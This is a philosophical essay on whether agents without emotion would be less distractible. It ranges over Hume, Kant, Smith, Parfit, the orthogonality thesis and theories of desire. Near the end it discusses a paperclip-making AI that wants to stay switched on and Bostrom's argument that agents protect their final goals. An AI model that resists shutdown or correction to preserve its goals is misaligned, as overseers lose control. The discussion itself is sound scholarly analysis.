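But narrowing the set of actions an agent considers saves just as much effort when it removes the best action as when it keeps it. The formalism covers useful and disastrous emotions equally well, so it shows how emotion could help a bounded agent but gives no evidence that it usually does. Changes to the utility function show this most clearly. A gloomy mood that lowered the utility of every outcome by the same amount would change no choices, since the best action would still rank highest. In severe depression, as Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz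 model it, every outcome has a utility of 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one action over another.

Engineers have since tried to show that emotion-like signals improve performance. One program that Li and colleagues review organised its memory by emotional similarity as well as meaning. Its accuracy was 51.1% on one dataset, against 46.1% for a version without the emotional signal, and 89.3% against 80.0% on another. Both datasets consisted of people expressing emotions, though, so we should expect information about emotion to help. The survey also covers critics, who object that emotional modules add overhead without improving how well a machine does its main task. In one robot assembly experiment, people rated an apologetic, expressive robot as more personable than a neutral one, but the work took significantly longer.

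Only a bounded agent needs a filter, because an unlimited one would consider the walls, the wagon and everything else before the fuse had burned at all. The filter doesn't have to be an emotion, but any filter must leave things out before the agent has examined them properly, so it will sometimes leave out things that matter.

### Judging before the end

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, compared emotions to a value function, the estimate of future reward that dopamine seems to help animals learn. The comparison came up in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to the transcript that accompanies Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever had read about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and afterwards took hours to choose his socks. (Apart from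 the socks, he sounds very like Elliot.)

Sutskever explained the comparison by describing how companies train AI models. A model may take many thousands of steps on a problem before it produces an answer that can be graded, and in the simplest kind of training it learns nothing until then. A value function would provide feedback along the way. A chess player who has just lost a piece for nothing doesn't need to finish the game to know that she made a mistake. Similarly, if an approach to a proof turned out to be hopeless after a thousand steps, the model could learn at once to avoid it in future.

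Sutskever didn't think machine learning had a great equivalent of emotion yet, because value functions didn't play a prominent part in training at the time. Patel objected that intermediate steps may be too varied for a model to learn what each is worth, and Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But he also said that anything a value function makes possible "you can do without, just more slowly". If so, the work a value function does matters only to agents that are short of time.

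Chess shows why a real agent can't check every possibility. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need 10¹⁰⁸ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. An unlimited agent would check them all, but the chess program Stockfish looks some way ahead and then quickly scores the positions it reaches. This scoring does the third job, though Stockfish has no feelings about the result.

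Quick verdicts like these can also go wrong. Early chess programs had a flaw called the horizon effect. A program that was bound to lose its queen might give up pawn after pawn to delay the loss, because each delay pushed the loss past the point where its search stopped. The program had no emotions, but it behaved as a person in denial might.

Sutskever suspects that human emotions work in so many situations because they are fairly simple. They evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors and still serve people well in a very different world. He mentions hunger as an exception, if it counts as an emotion, because it guides people badly when food is plentiful. A more complicated way of evaluating situations might be more accurate in familiar conditions but less dependable in unfamiliar ones, so an engineer who replaced emotion with one could build a less robust machine.

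### Threats and promises

The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason* that emotions help people by making them willing to act against their immediate interests. Suppose Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. If Smith takes it, Jones can go to court and get it back, but he will lose $300 in earnings, which leaves him $100 worse off than if he let the matter drop. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can safely take the briefcase.

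Now suppose that Jones has a temper, and that seeing Smith punished would be worth $150 to him. Going to court is now worth 200 − 300 + 150 = $50, so he would go. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to pay the $300. People who turn down unfair offers in the ultimatum game may benefit similarly outside the laboratory, where others can learn what they will put up with. Guilt can make promises credible, as anger does threats. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a business partner is a safer partner than someone who would cheat whenever he could get away with it.

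Jones's temper helps him only if Smith can detect it. Otherwise Smith may steal the briefcase anyway, and Jones will then spend $300 to recover $200. Frank therefore emphasized signs of emotion that are hard to fake, such as blushing.

Extra computing power helps with interruptions, relevance and early judgments, but it doesn't help Jones. If he cares only about money, thinking faster just makes him decide sooner to drop the case. So an unlimited agent may need some way to commit itself if it deals with others who can predict what it will do. It could do this without anger, by signing a contract with a penalty clause or paying a lawyer in advance to sue every thief. A computer program could also let others read its code.

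The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that a rational agent would adopt and act on a disposition to keep its commitments, even when breaking them would benefit it. Critics reply that if Jones is better off dropping the case once the briefcase is gone, then dropping it is the rational choice, and being the kind of person who wouldn't drop it was merely useful to him. If the critics are right, a limited amount of irrationality can be in an agent's interest. An agent that cares only about money ends up richer by being known for the anger that sends it to court, even though that anger is a distraction by the usual definition.

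### Curiosity by calculation

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the general argument that a machine would need emotions because emotions are useful. They accept that an agent must investigate its surroundings, but think that calculating the value of information can do the work of curiosity. The value of a piece of information is

(expected utility of choosing after learning it) − (expected utility of choosing now).

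They give the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt that might hide treasure. Suppose the chance of treasure is 2%, the treasure is worth 1,000 and digging costs 50. Digging straight away is worth 0.02 × 1,000 − 50 = −30, and leaving the patch alone is worth 0, so the agent shouldn't dig. With a perfect metal detector, the agent would dig only if the treasure was there, which is worth 0.02 × (1,000 − 50) = 19. So even an agent that takes no delight in discovery should use the detector if doing so costs less than 19.

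Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity is badly tuned. People were long happy to explain lightning by the anger of Thor, and students now find the mathematical explanation dull although it is much more useful. They make a similar argument about boredom. An agent facing many levers with unknown rewards should try a number of them and then keep pulling the best. They imagine that a superintelligence with a billion galaxies, wanting only tasty cheesecake, might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe and then make the best one until the end of time. A human would find this unbearable, but the superintelligence would have no reason to want variety.

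An unlimited agent would still lack information, so it would need to do the sum, but it could do so exactly. The sum is much harder for a bounded agent. In the treasure example, the probability and value of the treasure were given, but someone who looks into an odd fact often has no idea what she might find. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the textbook definition adds up the benefits of specific answers. They suggest that a mind could instead generalise from past cases in which odd facts proved useful, and adopt a policy such as always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom but looking into patches of dirt only when this takes little effort.

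That is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines need to enjoy discovery. But such a policy is a learned shortcut, and it can mislead an agent much as curiosity does. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues studied programs that earned rewards for encountering things they couldn't predict, a simple form of artificial curiosity. When they put a virtual television in a maze and let the program change the channel, its progress through the maze slowed drastically, because the next picture was always a surprise. A superintelligence would presumably have a better policy, but we can be sure that useless puzzles would never distract it only if it can work out the true value of every puzzle before starting.

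### When to stop thinking

Thinking also uses up time that may matter. Suppose an ambulance driver knows a reasonable route to a patient and could stop to study the map. He would have a 25% chance of finding a route 20 units better for the patient, so the expected benefit is 0.25 × 20 = 5 units. Studying the map would take two minutes, and each minute of delay would leave the patient 4 units worse off, a total loss of 8. The driver should set off now, because stopping would leave the patient 3 units worse off on average. An unlimited agent could study the map instantly, so it should always look.

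The driver also had to find out that the numbers were 5 and 8. If working them out takes 30 seconds, he loses 2 units and does worse than a colleague who simply drove off. He could first estimate whether the calculation was worth doing, but that estimate would take time too. At some point he has to act without having calculated whether to.

Suppose that half of his calls are like this one. In the other half the extra thought is worth 15, perhaps because the roads are more complicated, and the delay still costs 8. He could adopt any of these policies:

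| Policy | Average gain per call over setting off at once |
|---|---|
| Always set off at once | 0 |
| Always study the map | ½ × (5 − 8) + ½ × (15 − 8) = 2 |
| Work out the numbers first, then do whatever is best | ½ × 0 + ½ × 7 − 2 = 1.5 |
| Follow an instant hunch that is right nine times in ten | ½ × 0.9 × 7 + ½ × 0.1 × (−3) = 3 |

The driver who calculates never makes the wrong choice about the map, but he does worse than one who follows a hunch and chooses wrongly one time in ten. The hunch might be a feeling of unease about the route or, in a machine, the output of a small neural network. Hyvärinen has such cases in mind when he calls emotions boundedly rational, meaning they do about as well as the agent's limited information and computing power allow.

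The hunch does better here because the calculation is slow, and it would lose if calculating used up less than half a unit. But Gros, a theoretical physicist, argues in *Transhuman intelligences will be hyperemotional* that faster machines would still need emotions. He doubts that anything can maximise utility over the long term, given how much time, information and computing power this would take, and he sees emotional control as nature's solution. More intelligence opens up more options, and weighing them takes a more advanced method, so he expects very advanced AI to have extremely sophisticated emotions, though not especially intense ones.

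Gros is probably right that harder problems will use up much of the extra computing power. Whether the resulting machine would be emotional depends partly on how broadly we define emotion, since a definition that covers any fast way of comparing options would mean that the chess program Stockfish already has emotions.

### Checking and correcting

The popular claim therefore faces a dilemma. An agent with unlimited time and computation would have no need for shortcuts that could mislead it, but nobody can build one. A bounded agent, with limited time and computation, can exist, but it needs fast approximations that can mislead it as emotions do. The obvious reply is that a well-designed bounded agent would check its hunches and correct the bad ones.

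If the ambulance driver checked every hunch by calculating, his gain would be 1.5, as under the calculating policy. He would do better to check only the doubtful ones. Suppose his hunch feels weak on a fifth of his calls, and all of his mistakes are among them. Checking those calls reduces his average gain by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, but correcting the mistakes adds 0.5, so his gain rises from 3 to 3.1. The reply therefore works, but the improvement is small and depends on his sense of which hunches are doubtful, which is also a fast approximation.

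Interrupts are harder to check. Hyvärinen points out that they often have to break into deliberate thought, and that an interrupt a person could weaken at will would be as useless as a fire alarm switched off for being too loud. An agent could partly get around this by acting on the interrupt first and checking it while acting. The Stoic philosopher who turned pale in the storm, but then declined to agree that anything terrible was happening, did something similar.

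An agent can also correct its approximations later, when there is no hurry. Machines could have an advantage here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection may have needed millions of examples to shape an emotion. A machine could replay thousands of simulated emergencies overnight and adjust its alarms accordingly. Humans also learn from experience, but Simon warned that someone who fails to cope with an emergency and suffers for it may react even more hastily the next time.

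A machine that retuned itself well might be much less distractible than any human, mostly because of the good tuning and little because it lacked serotonin. The machine would still make mistakes, because even a well-set alarm often goes off when nothing is wrong.

Checking whether a threat is worth carrying out can do actual harm. If Jones cools down after the theft, looks at the figures again and drops the charges, he saves $100. But Smith will take the briefcase if he can see in advance that Jones will do this.

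## Whether reason alone can set final goals

The ambulance driver could work out whether to study the map because he already wanted his patient to live, and Jones could work out whether to sue because he already wanted his money. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that reasoning can show people how to get what they want but can't give them anything to want for its own sake. If he was right, Durrani's question about what logic could motivate a soldier to die for his country applies to every other goal too. Immanuel Kant and his successors disagree. Their dispute matters here because an agent without desires might be perfectly objective, or it might have no reason to do anything.

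### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, attacks the popular picture of reason and passion fighting for control of a person, in which reason ought to win. By "passion" he means almost any emotion or desire. In modern terms, his argument goes like this:

1. Reasoning can establish what is true, including what leads to what.
2. No truth moves an agent to act unless it bears on something the agent already wants.
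3. So reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one, as when a woman who wants to see her sister finds out about a train and comes to want to catch it.
4. A final goal doesn't serve any other goal, so it must come from a desire that reasoning did not produce.

Hume supports the second step by considering each kind of reasoning. A merchant adds up what he owes someone, but the total matters to him only because he wants to pay his debt and go on trading. Learning that one thing causes another has no effect on a person who is indifferent to both. Hume adds that if reason can't push anyone towards anything, it can't hold back a passion either, since only an opposite push could do that. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

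Hume also argues that a passion can't be true or false. A belief represents the world and can misrepresent it, but he says that a man's anger no more represents something else than his height does. This seems wrong about anger, which is usually about something, but the argument above doesn't depend on it. On Hume's view, a passion can be unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop once he learns that it isn't. Without such a mistake, the passion can't be criticised as unreasonable. In Hume's most notorious example, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

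Hume thought that some passions are usually calm, such as kindness to children, the love of life and a general desire for what is good. People know these passions more by their effects than by how they feel, and mistake them for reason because reasoning is calm too. When a furious man decides not to send an insulting letter, Hume would say that a calm passion, perhaps concern for his career, has outweighed a violent one. Hume could also explain why some people seem to act on reason alone. An unemotional executive who spends ten years cutting costs is acting on a strong but calm desire.

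### Lists, records and desires

Modern defenders of Hume often start from a story by Elizabeth Anscombe, which Sobel and Copp (2001) retell in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is like the list because the world is supposed to fit it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

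Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, turned the metaphor into a claim about what beliefs and desires do. If a woman believes there is milk in the fridge and then sees that there isn't, her belief tends to disappear. If she wants there to be milk in the fridge, she still wants it when she sees none, and may go to the shop as a result. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out the argument Smith builds on this difference. Anyone with a motive for acting has a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit. Desire is the only such state, so every motive includes a desire.

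One could object that a belief might have both directions of fit. Smith thinks this is incoherent, because the same state would have to both disappear and persist when the person sees the empty fridge. Bromwich replies that the two directions could concern different things. A man who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if he found a decisive reason to think it false, but the belief disposes him to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. Smith also points to depressed people who seem to keep their moral beliefs while losing all motivation to act on them. Bromwich answers that depression distorts thinking as well as motivation, so their beliefs may not have survived intact.

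Sobel and Copp object to the definition itself. An experienced driver sees what looks like water on a hot road and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could say that beliefs disappear only when people trust what they see, but that would use the idea of belief to explain what belief is. Some desires also disappear when the world doesn't match them, as when a fan stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts losing. These cases show that the definition is rough, but they don't show that a belief can motivate anyone by itself.

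Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a bigger worry, that the theory could be trivial. If anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition. A follower of Kant can accept that and still deny that the desire has to come before the reasoning. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made this point in 1970. Some desires, such as hunger, simply arise, but a person can reach others by deliberating. If a woman decides that she has good reason to see a dentist and therefore wants to go, her desire may come from her reasoning. So even if direction of fit shows that all action involves desire, it doesn't show where final goals come from.

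### Caring about the future

Nagel's main example of how reason can motivate action was prudence. Suppose a woman knows she will be in Rome in six weeks and will have good reason to speak Italian there, but she has no interest in Italian today. Nagel thinks she still has a reason to start learning it now, because she will have a reason to speak it later and both times belong to her life. Ignoring the later reason means treating the present as if it were the only real time. He thinks someone who understands this can act on it without an extra desire for her own future welfare.

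A Humean would say that she does have such a desire, but that it is a calm passion, so steady that she mistakes it for reason. Nagel objects that this makes prudence a matter of luck, because a woman who happened to lack the desire would have no reason to save for an old age she fully expected to reach. The Humean has to accept this. She will be poor and may be furious when she is old, but on Hume's view she hasn't made a mistake. She only lacks a concern that nearly everyone has. People's behaviour can't settle the matter, since someone with a calm concern for her future and someone who simply recognises a reason would both buy the Italian textbook.

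Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, which is a harder case for Hume. The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will be just as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one to feel it. When Tuesday comes, he minds it as much as anyone. By Hume's test, nothing is wrong with his preference. Parfit disagreed, because pain coming on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. If he is right, at least one preference is irrational even though it involves no factual error, and there are probably others.

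A Humean could accept the result, as Hume accepted that people may prefer what they know to be their lesser good. But a Humean could also criticise the man because his preferences conflict over time. Suppose he expects a mild ache on Wednesday. On Monday he pays $1 to have agony on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday morning he pays another $1 to change back. He is now $2 poorer and still faces the mild ache on Wednesday.

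But this criticism leaves out what seems wrong with him. If the man foresees his change of heart, he can make Monday's deal irreversible. He then avoids wasting the second dollar but suffers the agony.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, holds that reason requires some final desires to be suitably general and to fit together, and he isn't persuaded by Parfit's criticisms. An exception for Tuesdays is not very general. But this requirement goes beyond Hume, since it lets us criticise a desire that doesn't rest on a false belief. A lack of generality also doesn't explain what is wrong with the exception, because a man who cared about none of his future pain would have a simpler and more general attitude than Parfit's man does.

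Sharon Street, a philosopher sympathetic to Hume, argued in 2009 that once we describe such a person fully enough to make him coherent, he seems strange rather than irrational. Her claim is hard to judge fairly, since everyone who considers the case cares about pain. Still, Parfit's is probably the objection to Hume that most people would find convincing.

### Whether taking the means is a command of reason

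Hume seems to leave reason only one practical role, finding the means to people's ends. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that even this needs more than Hume allows. Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* that she is interested in people who fail to take obvious and available means to their ends. For example, a man might want to keep his teeth, know that brushing would help and have a toothbrush in his hand, but not brush. He isn't unreasonable in either of Hume's two ways, because he has no false belief and hasn't chosen a bad means, having chosen none at all.

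To call this man irrational, we seem to need a principle that people ought to take the means to their ends. The principle applies whatever a person wants, so it can't depend on his having any particular desire. Finlay (2023) describes in *Against All Reason?* how rationalists use this point against Hume's followers. They argue that anyone who accepts the principle has accepted one command of pure reason, and then has no obvious grounds for ruling out others, including moral ones.

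Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nobody is required to take the means to any end unless there are also principles about which ends to adopt. Suppose a man's end is just whatever he wants most, and his actions show what he wants most. If he doesn't brush his teeth, then healthy teeth weren't his end after all. He can never fail to take the means to his ends, so a requirement to take them can't guide him.

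The instrumental principle, which requires agents to take the means to their ends, can guide an agent only if his end is something he has reason to pursue or has committed himself to. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, similarly denies that anyone has to take the means to an end she merely desires. For example, an addict who hates his craving isn't irrational for not calling a dealer.

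Hume's defenders have two different answers. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu tries to show how a Humean agent could act irrationally. He distinguishes the lasting strength of a desire from how strongly it motivates someone at a given moment. Suppose a woman's desire to save money has a strength of 10 and her desire for cake has a strength of 4. If the smell of a bakery triples the momentary force of her desire for cake to 12, she buys the cake, although saving the money would satisfy her desires better. This allows for a gap between what she wants most and what she does, much like the gap Loewenstein found in people with strong cravings. But it doesn't explain why her lasting desires should have authority over the momentary ones, which was Korsgaard's question.

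Finlay denies that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. He argues that a genuine requirement of reason must be possible to violate and reasonable to expect of people, and that no version of this one meets both conditions. If reason required people simply to take the means to their ends, a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it would be required to steal. It would be more sensible to require him to take the means or give up the end. But he might also value world peace and believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. He isn't irrational for refusing to do that, or for continuing to value peace. So the principle must apply to something stronger than desire, such as willing an end, and Finlay thinks it fails there too.

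Finlay's answer is awkward for anyone who admires the ideal reasoning agent, which by definition takes the best means to its ends. If no principle requires people to do the same, a panicking man differs from that agent but hasn't broken any requirement of reason. He might still wish he were calmer, because panic stops him getting what he wants.

### A will with no inclinations to resist

Kant comes closer than any other major philosopher to defending the popular idea of an agent that acts well because it feels no temptation. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a holy will, one that always does what reason requires. People experience reason's requirements as commands because they also have inclinations, such as hunger and ambition, that conflict with them. A holy will has nothing to resist, so the word "ought" doesn't apply to it. Kant also writes in the *Groundwork*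 that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, though he later viewed them more favorably.

Kant thought that a being like this would still act, because reason has a law of its own, the categorical imperative. Under one version of the law, we must act only on principles that we could will everyone to act on. A man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will, violates this law. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises and his plan couldn't work, so he can't consistently will that everyone act as he does. A holy will would never make such a promise. Kant also thought that rational beings must adopt some positive goals, including the happiness of others. He held that the respect people feel for the moral law results from reason's influence on them and is not the source of that influence.

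Hume would reply that the borrower has learned a fact about what happens when everybody lies, and that a being that wants nothing has no reason to care about that fact. If the holy will reliably avoids lying promises, it has a state that disposes it to be honest, which is a desire in the broad sense. Hume could say that this being has one very calm passion, which Kant has called reason.

But the Kantian can accept Hume's use of the word "desire" and still claim that every rational being would have this desire just by being rational. No definition of desire rules that out. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argues that Humeans can't refute Kant merely by saying that reason doesn't motivate. If there were a sound argument that every rational agent must keep its promises, an agent that understood it but had no motivation to keep its promises would be less than fully rational.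 So doubts about whether reason can motivate depend on a prior doubt about whether any such argument exists.

The answer therefore depends on Kant's argument for the moral law, which is notoriously hard to follow. Smith accepts something close to Kant's conclusion that we must treat people always as ends and never merely as means, but admits he doesn't understand the reasoning well enough to evaluate it.

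### Taking away every desire

If Hume is right, removing every desire from an agent doesn't make it more objective. It could know that a bridge was about to collapse and who was standing on it, and still have no reason to shout a warning. Like the severely depressed agent in Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz's model, it would value every outcome equally. We admire an objective judge because she wants to reach the right verdict and doesn't care which side she pleases. If she didn't care about reaching the right verdict either, she would have no reason to listen to the evidence.

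If Kant is right, an agent without inclinations could still act, and all ideal agents would share some goals. Smith has spent three decades trying to show something similar without giving up Hume's view that desires are what move people. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he suggested that perfect reasoners would converge on the same final desires. He now calls that argument a failure. Two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and one not, could each find grounds for rejecting the other's premises and end up with different desires. We could not say which of them reasoned ideally without already knowing what is worth wanting.

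Smith's new argument begins with the claim that an ideal agent does what it has most reason to do in a wide range of circumstances, not just by luck. But its own later desires could conflict with its present ones, a problem he credits Nagel with noticing, and other agents could get in its way. He concludes that ideal agents must want everyone to have the ability to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere when others use that ability. Because these desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, every possible ideal agent has them.

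This result would be remarkable, but it depends on how Smith defines the ideal agent. He assumes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, who don't interfere either. An agent surrounded by thieves might protect its plans better by dominating them, though Smith would answer that it could do so only while it stayed stronger. A Humean could also accept that Smith's ideal agent is more secure without agreeing that it is more rational. Smith postpones the argument that his conception of the ideal agent is the best one.

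### Intelligence and final goals

Much of the modern debate is about which agents are possible, not which are ideal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

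Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that the thesis is trivial for a machine with a separate utility function, since its programmers could replace the function without changing the rest. Programmers did something similar when they adapted Stockfish to play antichess, in which a player wins by losing all her pieces. For agents whose goals aren't stored separately, including humans, the thesis needs more argument.

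Hume's theory supports the thesis, because if beliefs can't motivate, learning more will never by itself make the paperclip machine want something else. Bostrom claims the thesis could survive even if Hume were wrong. Moral beliefs might give the machine some motivation, but a stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh it. The machine might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it might find excellent plans by a process so unlike human thought that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Even if Kant is right about every fully rational agent, the paperclip machine would still be possible, because it could, perhaps like Parfit's man, be very intelligent without being fully rational.

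Armstrong acknowledges that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't pursue it effectively. He therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. Anyone who still denies the thesis, he argues, must believe that some ordinary goal is impossible for any efficient agent to have, and that a human society would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal even if it had a strong motive, vast resources and a million years. This is a good argument that strange and intelligent agents could exist, though Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved that people could build them.

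The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that its goal was pointless or wrong and give it up. Armstrong cites a version by András Kornai, based on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's work. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that action requires. She must therefore, he thought, claim a right to them, and since she claims it only because she is an agent, she must grant the same right to every other agent. The step from valuing freedom to claiming a right to it is doubtful. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips could want to stay switched on without believing that anyone had a duty to leave it on.

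Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon put the objection differently in 2021, arguing that the usual warnings about superintelligence rely on two ideas of intelligence. The machine is supposed to be able to outthink people about everything, yet its intelligence covers only the choice of means, so it never questions its goal. A machine that capable could surely ask whether a goal such as making paperclips was worth pursuing.

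An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips could ask whether to keep that goal, but it would need some standard for answering. If its only standard is the number of paperclips, the answer is yes. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals, much as a woman might refuse heroin because of what she cares about today. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping its word as a final goal so that others will trust it, but even that agent would choose the new goal because doing so served the old one.

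Reflection could overturn the goal altogether only if some reasons applied to an agent whatever it wanted, as Kant and Parfit believed and Hume denied. The machine would also have to recognise those reasons and care enough to act on them. Human history gives little reason to assume that an intelligent machine would care. Armstrong notes that highly intelligent scientists have held every sort of moral outlook, from the humane Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. A few scientists can't show how a far more intelligent mind would behave, but Armstrong's advice doesn't depend on them. He tells designers to work carefully on giving a machine the goals they want it to have, rather than rely on intelligence to produce good ones.

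## Whether a goal has to be felt

Armstrong's advice to designers assumes that a machine can have goals. A machine that makes paperclips presumably feels nothing when it runs out of wire, and some philosophers would conclude that it doesn't want paperclips. It does want them by definition if "desire" is used in the broad sense that doesn't require feeling, but not everyone accepts that sense. If desires have to be felt, and Hume was right that final goals come from desires, then an agent without affect has no final goals, and so can't be distracted from them.

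### Three accounts of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a woman called Nora who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and find the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies make up the desire and which only usually accompany it. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) lists three main answers: that desires essentially lead to action, that they essentially involve pleasure, and that they essentially make reward-based learning possible.

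On the action account, the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The mention of belief excludes tics, so a woman who stutters doesn't count as wanting to stutter. But the account still seems to count some dispositions as desires when they aren't. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault may serve that way, though he very much wants to avoid a double fault. The account also seems to exclude some real desires. An applicant can want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does, and no action of hers could bring that about.

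On the pleasure account, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the desire seems to be satisfied and displeasure when it seems not to be. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, thinks the account should appeal instead to the pleasure of imagining the thing desired. He describes a woman who wants to see an obscure sport again, but only because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. She would lose interest if she learned that she will. So she isn't disposed to feel pleasure when her desire seems to be satisfied, but imagining the sport pleases her now.

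Schroeder defended the learning account in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*. On his view, an animal desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. When Nora gets her tea, her brain strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, much as juice trained the monkeys in the dopamine experiments. Her desire normally causes her to act and to feel pleased, as a cold causes a cough. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, would instead identify her desire with her reward system's prediction that tea will be rewarding.

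According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* treats two meanings of "reward" as one. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or has worked for, while in learning theory it is whatever strengthens behaviour. A theory of reinforcement reveals the nature of desire only if the two are the same, which isn't obvious.

These accounts disagree about chess programs. On the action account, Stockfish wants to win if we count its estimates of positions as beliefs. On the pleasure account it doesn't, unless it has feelings that nobody has detected. On the learning account it doesn't either, because it learns nothing from the games it plays. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, with wins as its reward, so on this account perhaps it wanted to win during training. But if its developers switched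 off the learning, the desire would disappear, even though the program would play as well as before.

Taken literally, the learning account has the equally odd consequence that a woman who lost the ability to learn from rewards would stop wanting to see her children, even if she still called them every Sunday and was delighted when they answered.

The learning account of desire handles moods better than accounts based on action or pleasure. A mother may do more for her daughter when cheerful and wide awake than when sad or sleepy, but we wouldn't normally say that she cares less about the girl's welfare when she is sad or sleepy. We would have to say so if the strength of a desire were just the strength of the disposition to act. The pleasure account has similar trouble, since the thought of a dog biting her daughter may upset the mother far more than the thought of chickenpox, even if she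 thinks the two equally bad for the girl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the learning account lets the desire stay constant while its effects vary. So do holistic accounts, on which having a desire means having enough of the usual signs.

This affects what counts as a distraction. If the mother's desire for her daughter's welfare is constant, her low mood distracts her from something she wants. If her desire is only as strong as her current disposition to act on it, she wants her daughter's welfare less this evening, and the mood hasn't distracted her from anything.

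### Vulcans and Weather Watchers

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers uses imaginary beings he calls philosophical Vulcans to test whether wanting requires feeling. They consciously see, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The Vulcans of *Star Trek*, by contrast, have emotions and learn to control them. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat a good meal for enjoyment, but she might spend her life on physics because she judges that advancing science is important. Chalmers thinks it is hard to deny that she wants to advance science, since she picks projects that serve this aim and does what she thinks will complete them.

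Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they can't do anything and aren't disposed to try. One of them might long for sunshine and be miserable when it rains. If this story makes sense, an agent can want something without any tendency to bring it about.

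A defender of the action account might reply that the Weather Watchers would do something about the rain if they thought they could. Strawson stipulates that they wouldn't, but we can fairly ask whether someone who wouldn't press a button marked "sun" still longs for sunshine in any meaningful sense. Smithies thinks the longing would still give them a reason to press it. If Weather Watchers came to believe that incantations brought sunshine, their pleasure at the thought of sunshine would give them a reason to try one, even though they felt no urge to do so.

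Smithies's argument against the Vulcans also concerns reasons. It relies on the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought that this disposition, by itself, gave the man no reason to turn on a radio. According to Smithies, the man lacks pleasure in the thought of radios being on. Smithies also uses David Lewis's case of a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has different effects. Suppose the madman's hand is over a flame and his agony motivates him to keep it there. The action account implies that he wants the pain to continue, which is very hard to believe.

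| | What they do | What they feel | Do they want it, on the action account? | On the pleasure account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan scientist | Works to advance science | No pleasure in it | Yes | No |
| Weather Watcher | Nothing | Pleasure in imagining sunshine | No | Yes |
| Quinn's man | Turns on radios | No pleasure in it | Yes | No |
| Lewis's madman | Prolongs his pain | Agony | Yes, he wants more pain | No, he wants it to stop |

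The stories don't specify how anyone learns, so the learning account gives no verdict.

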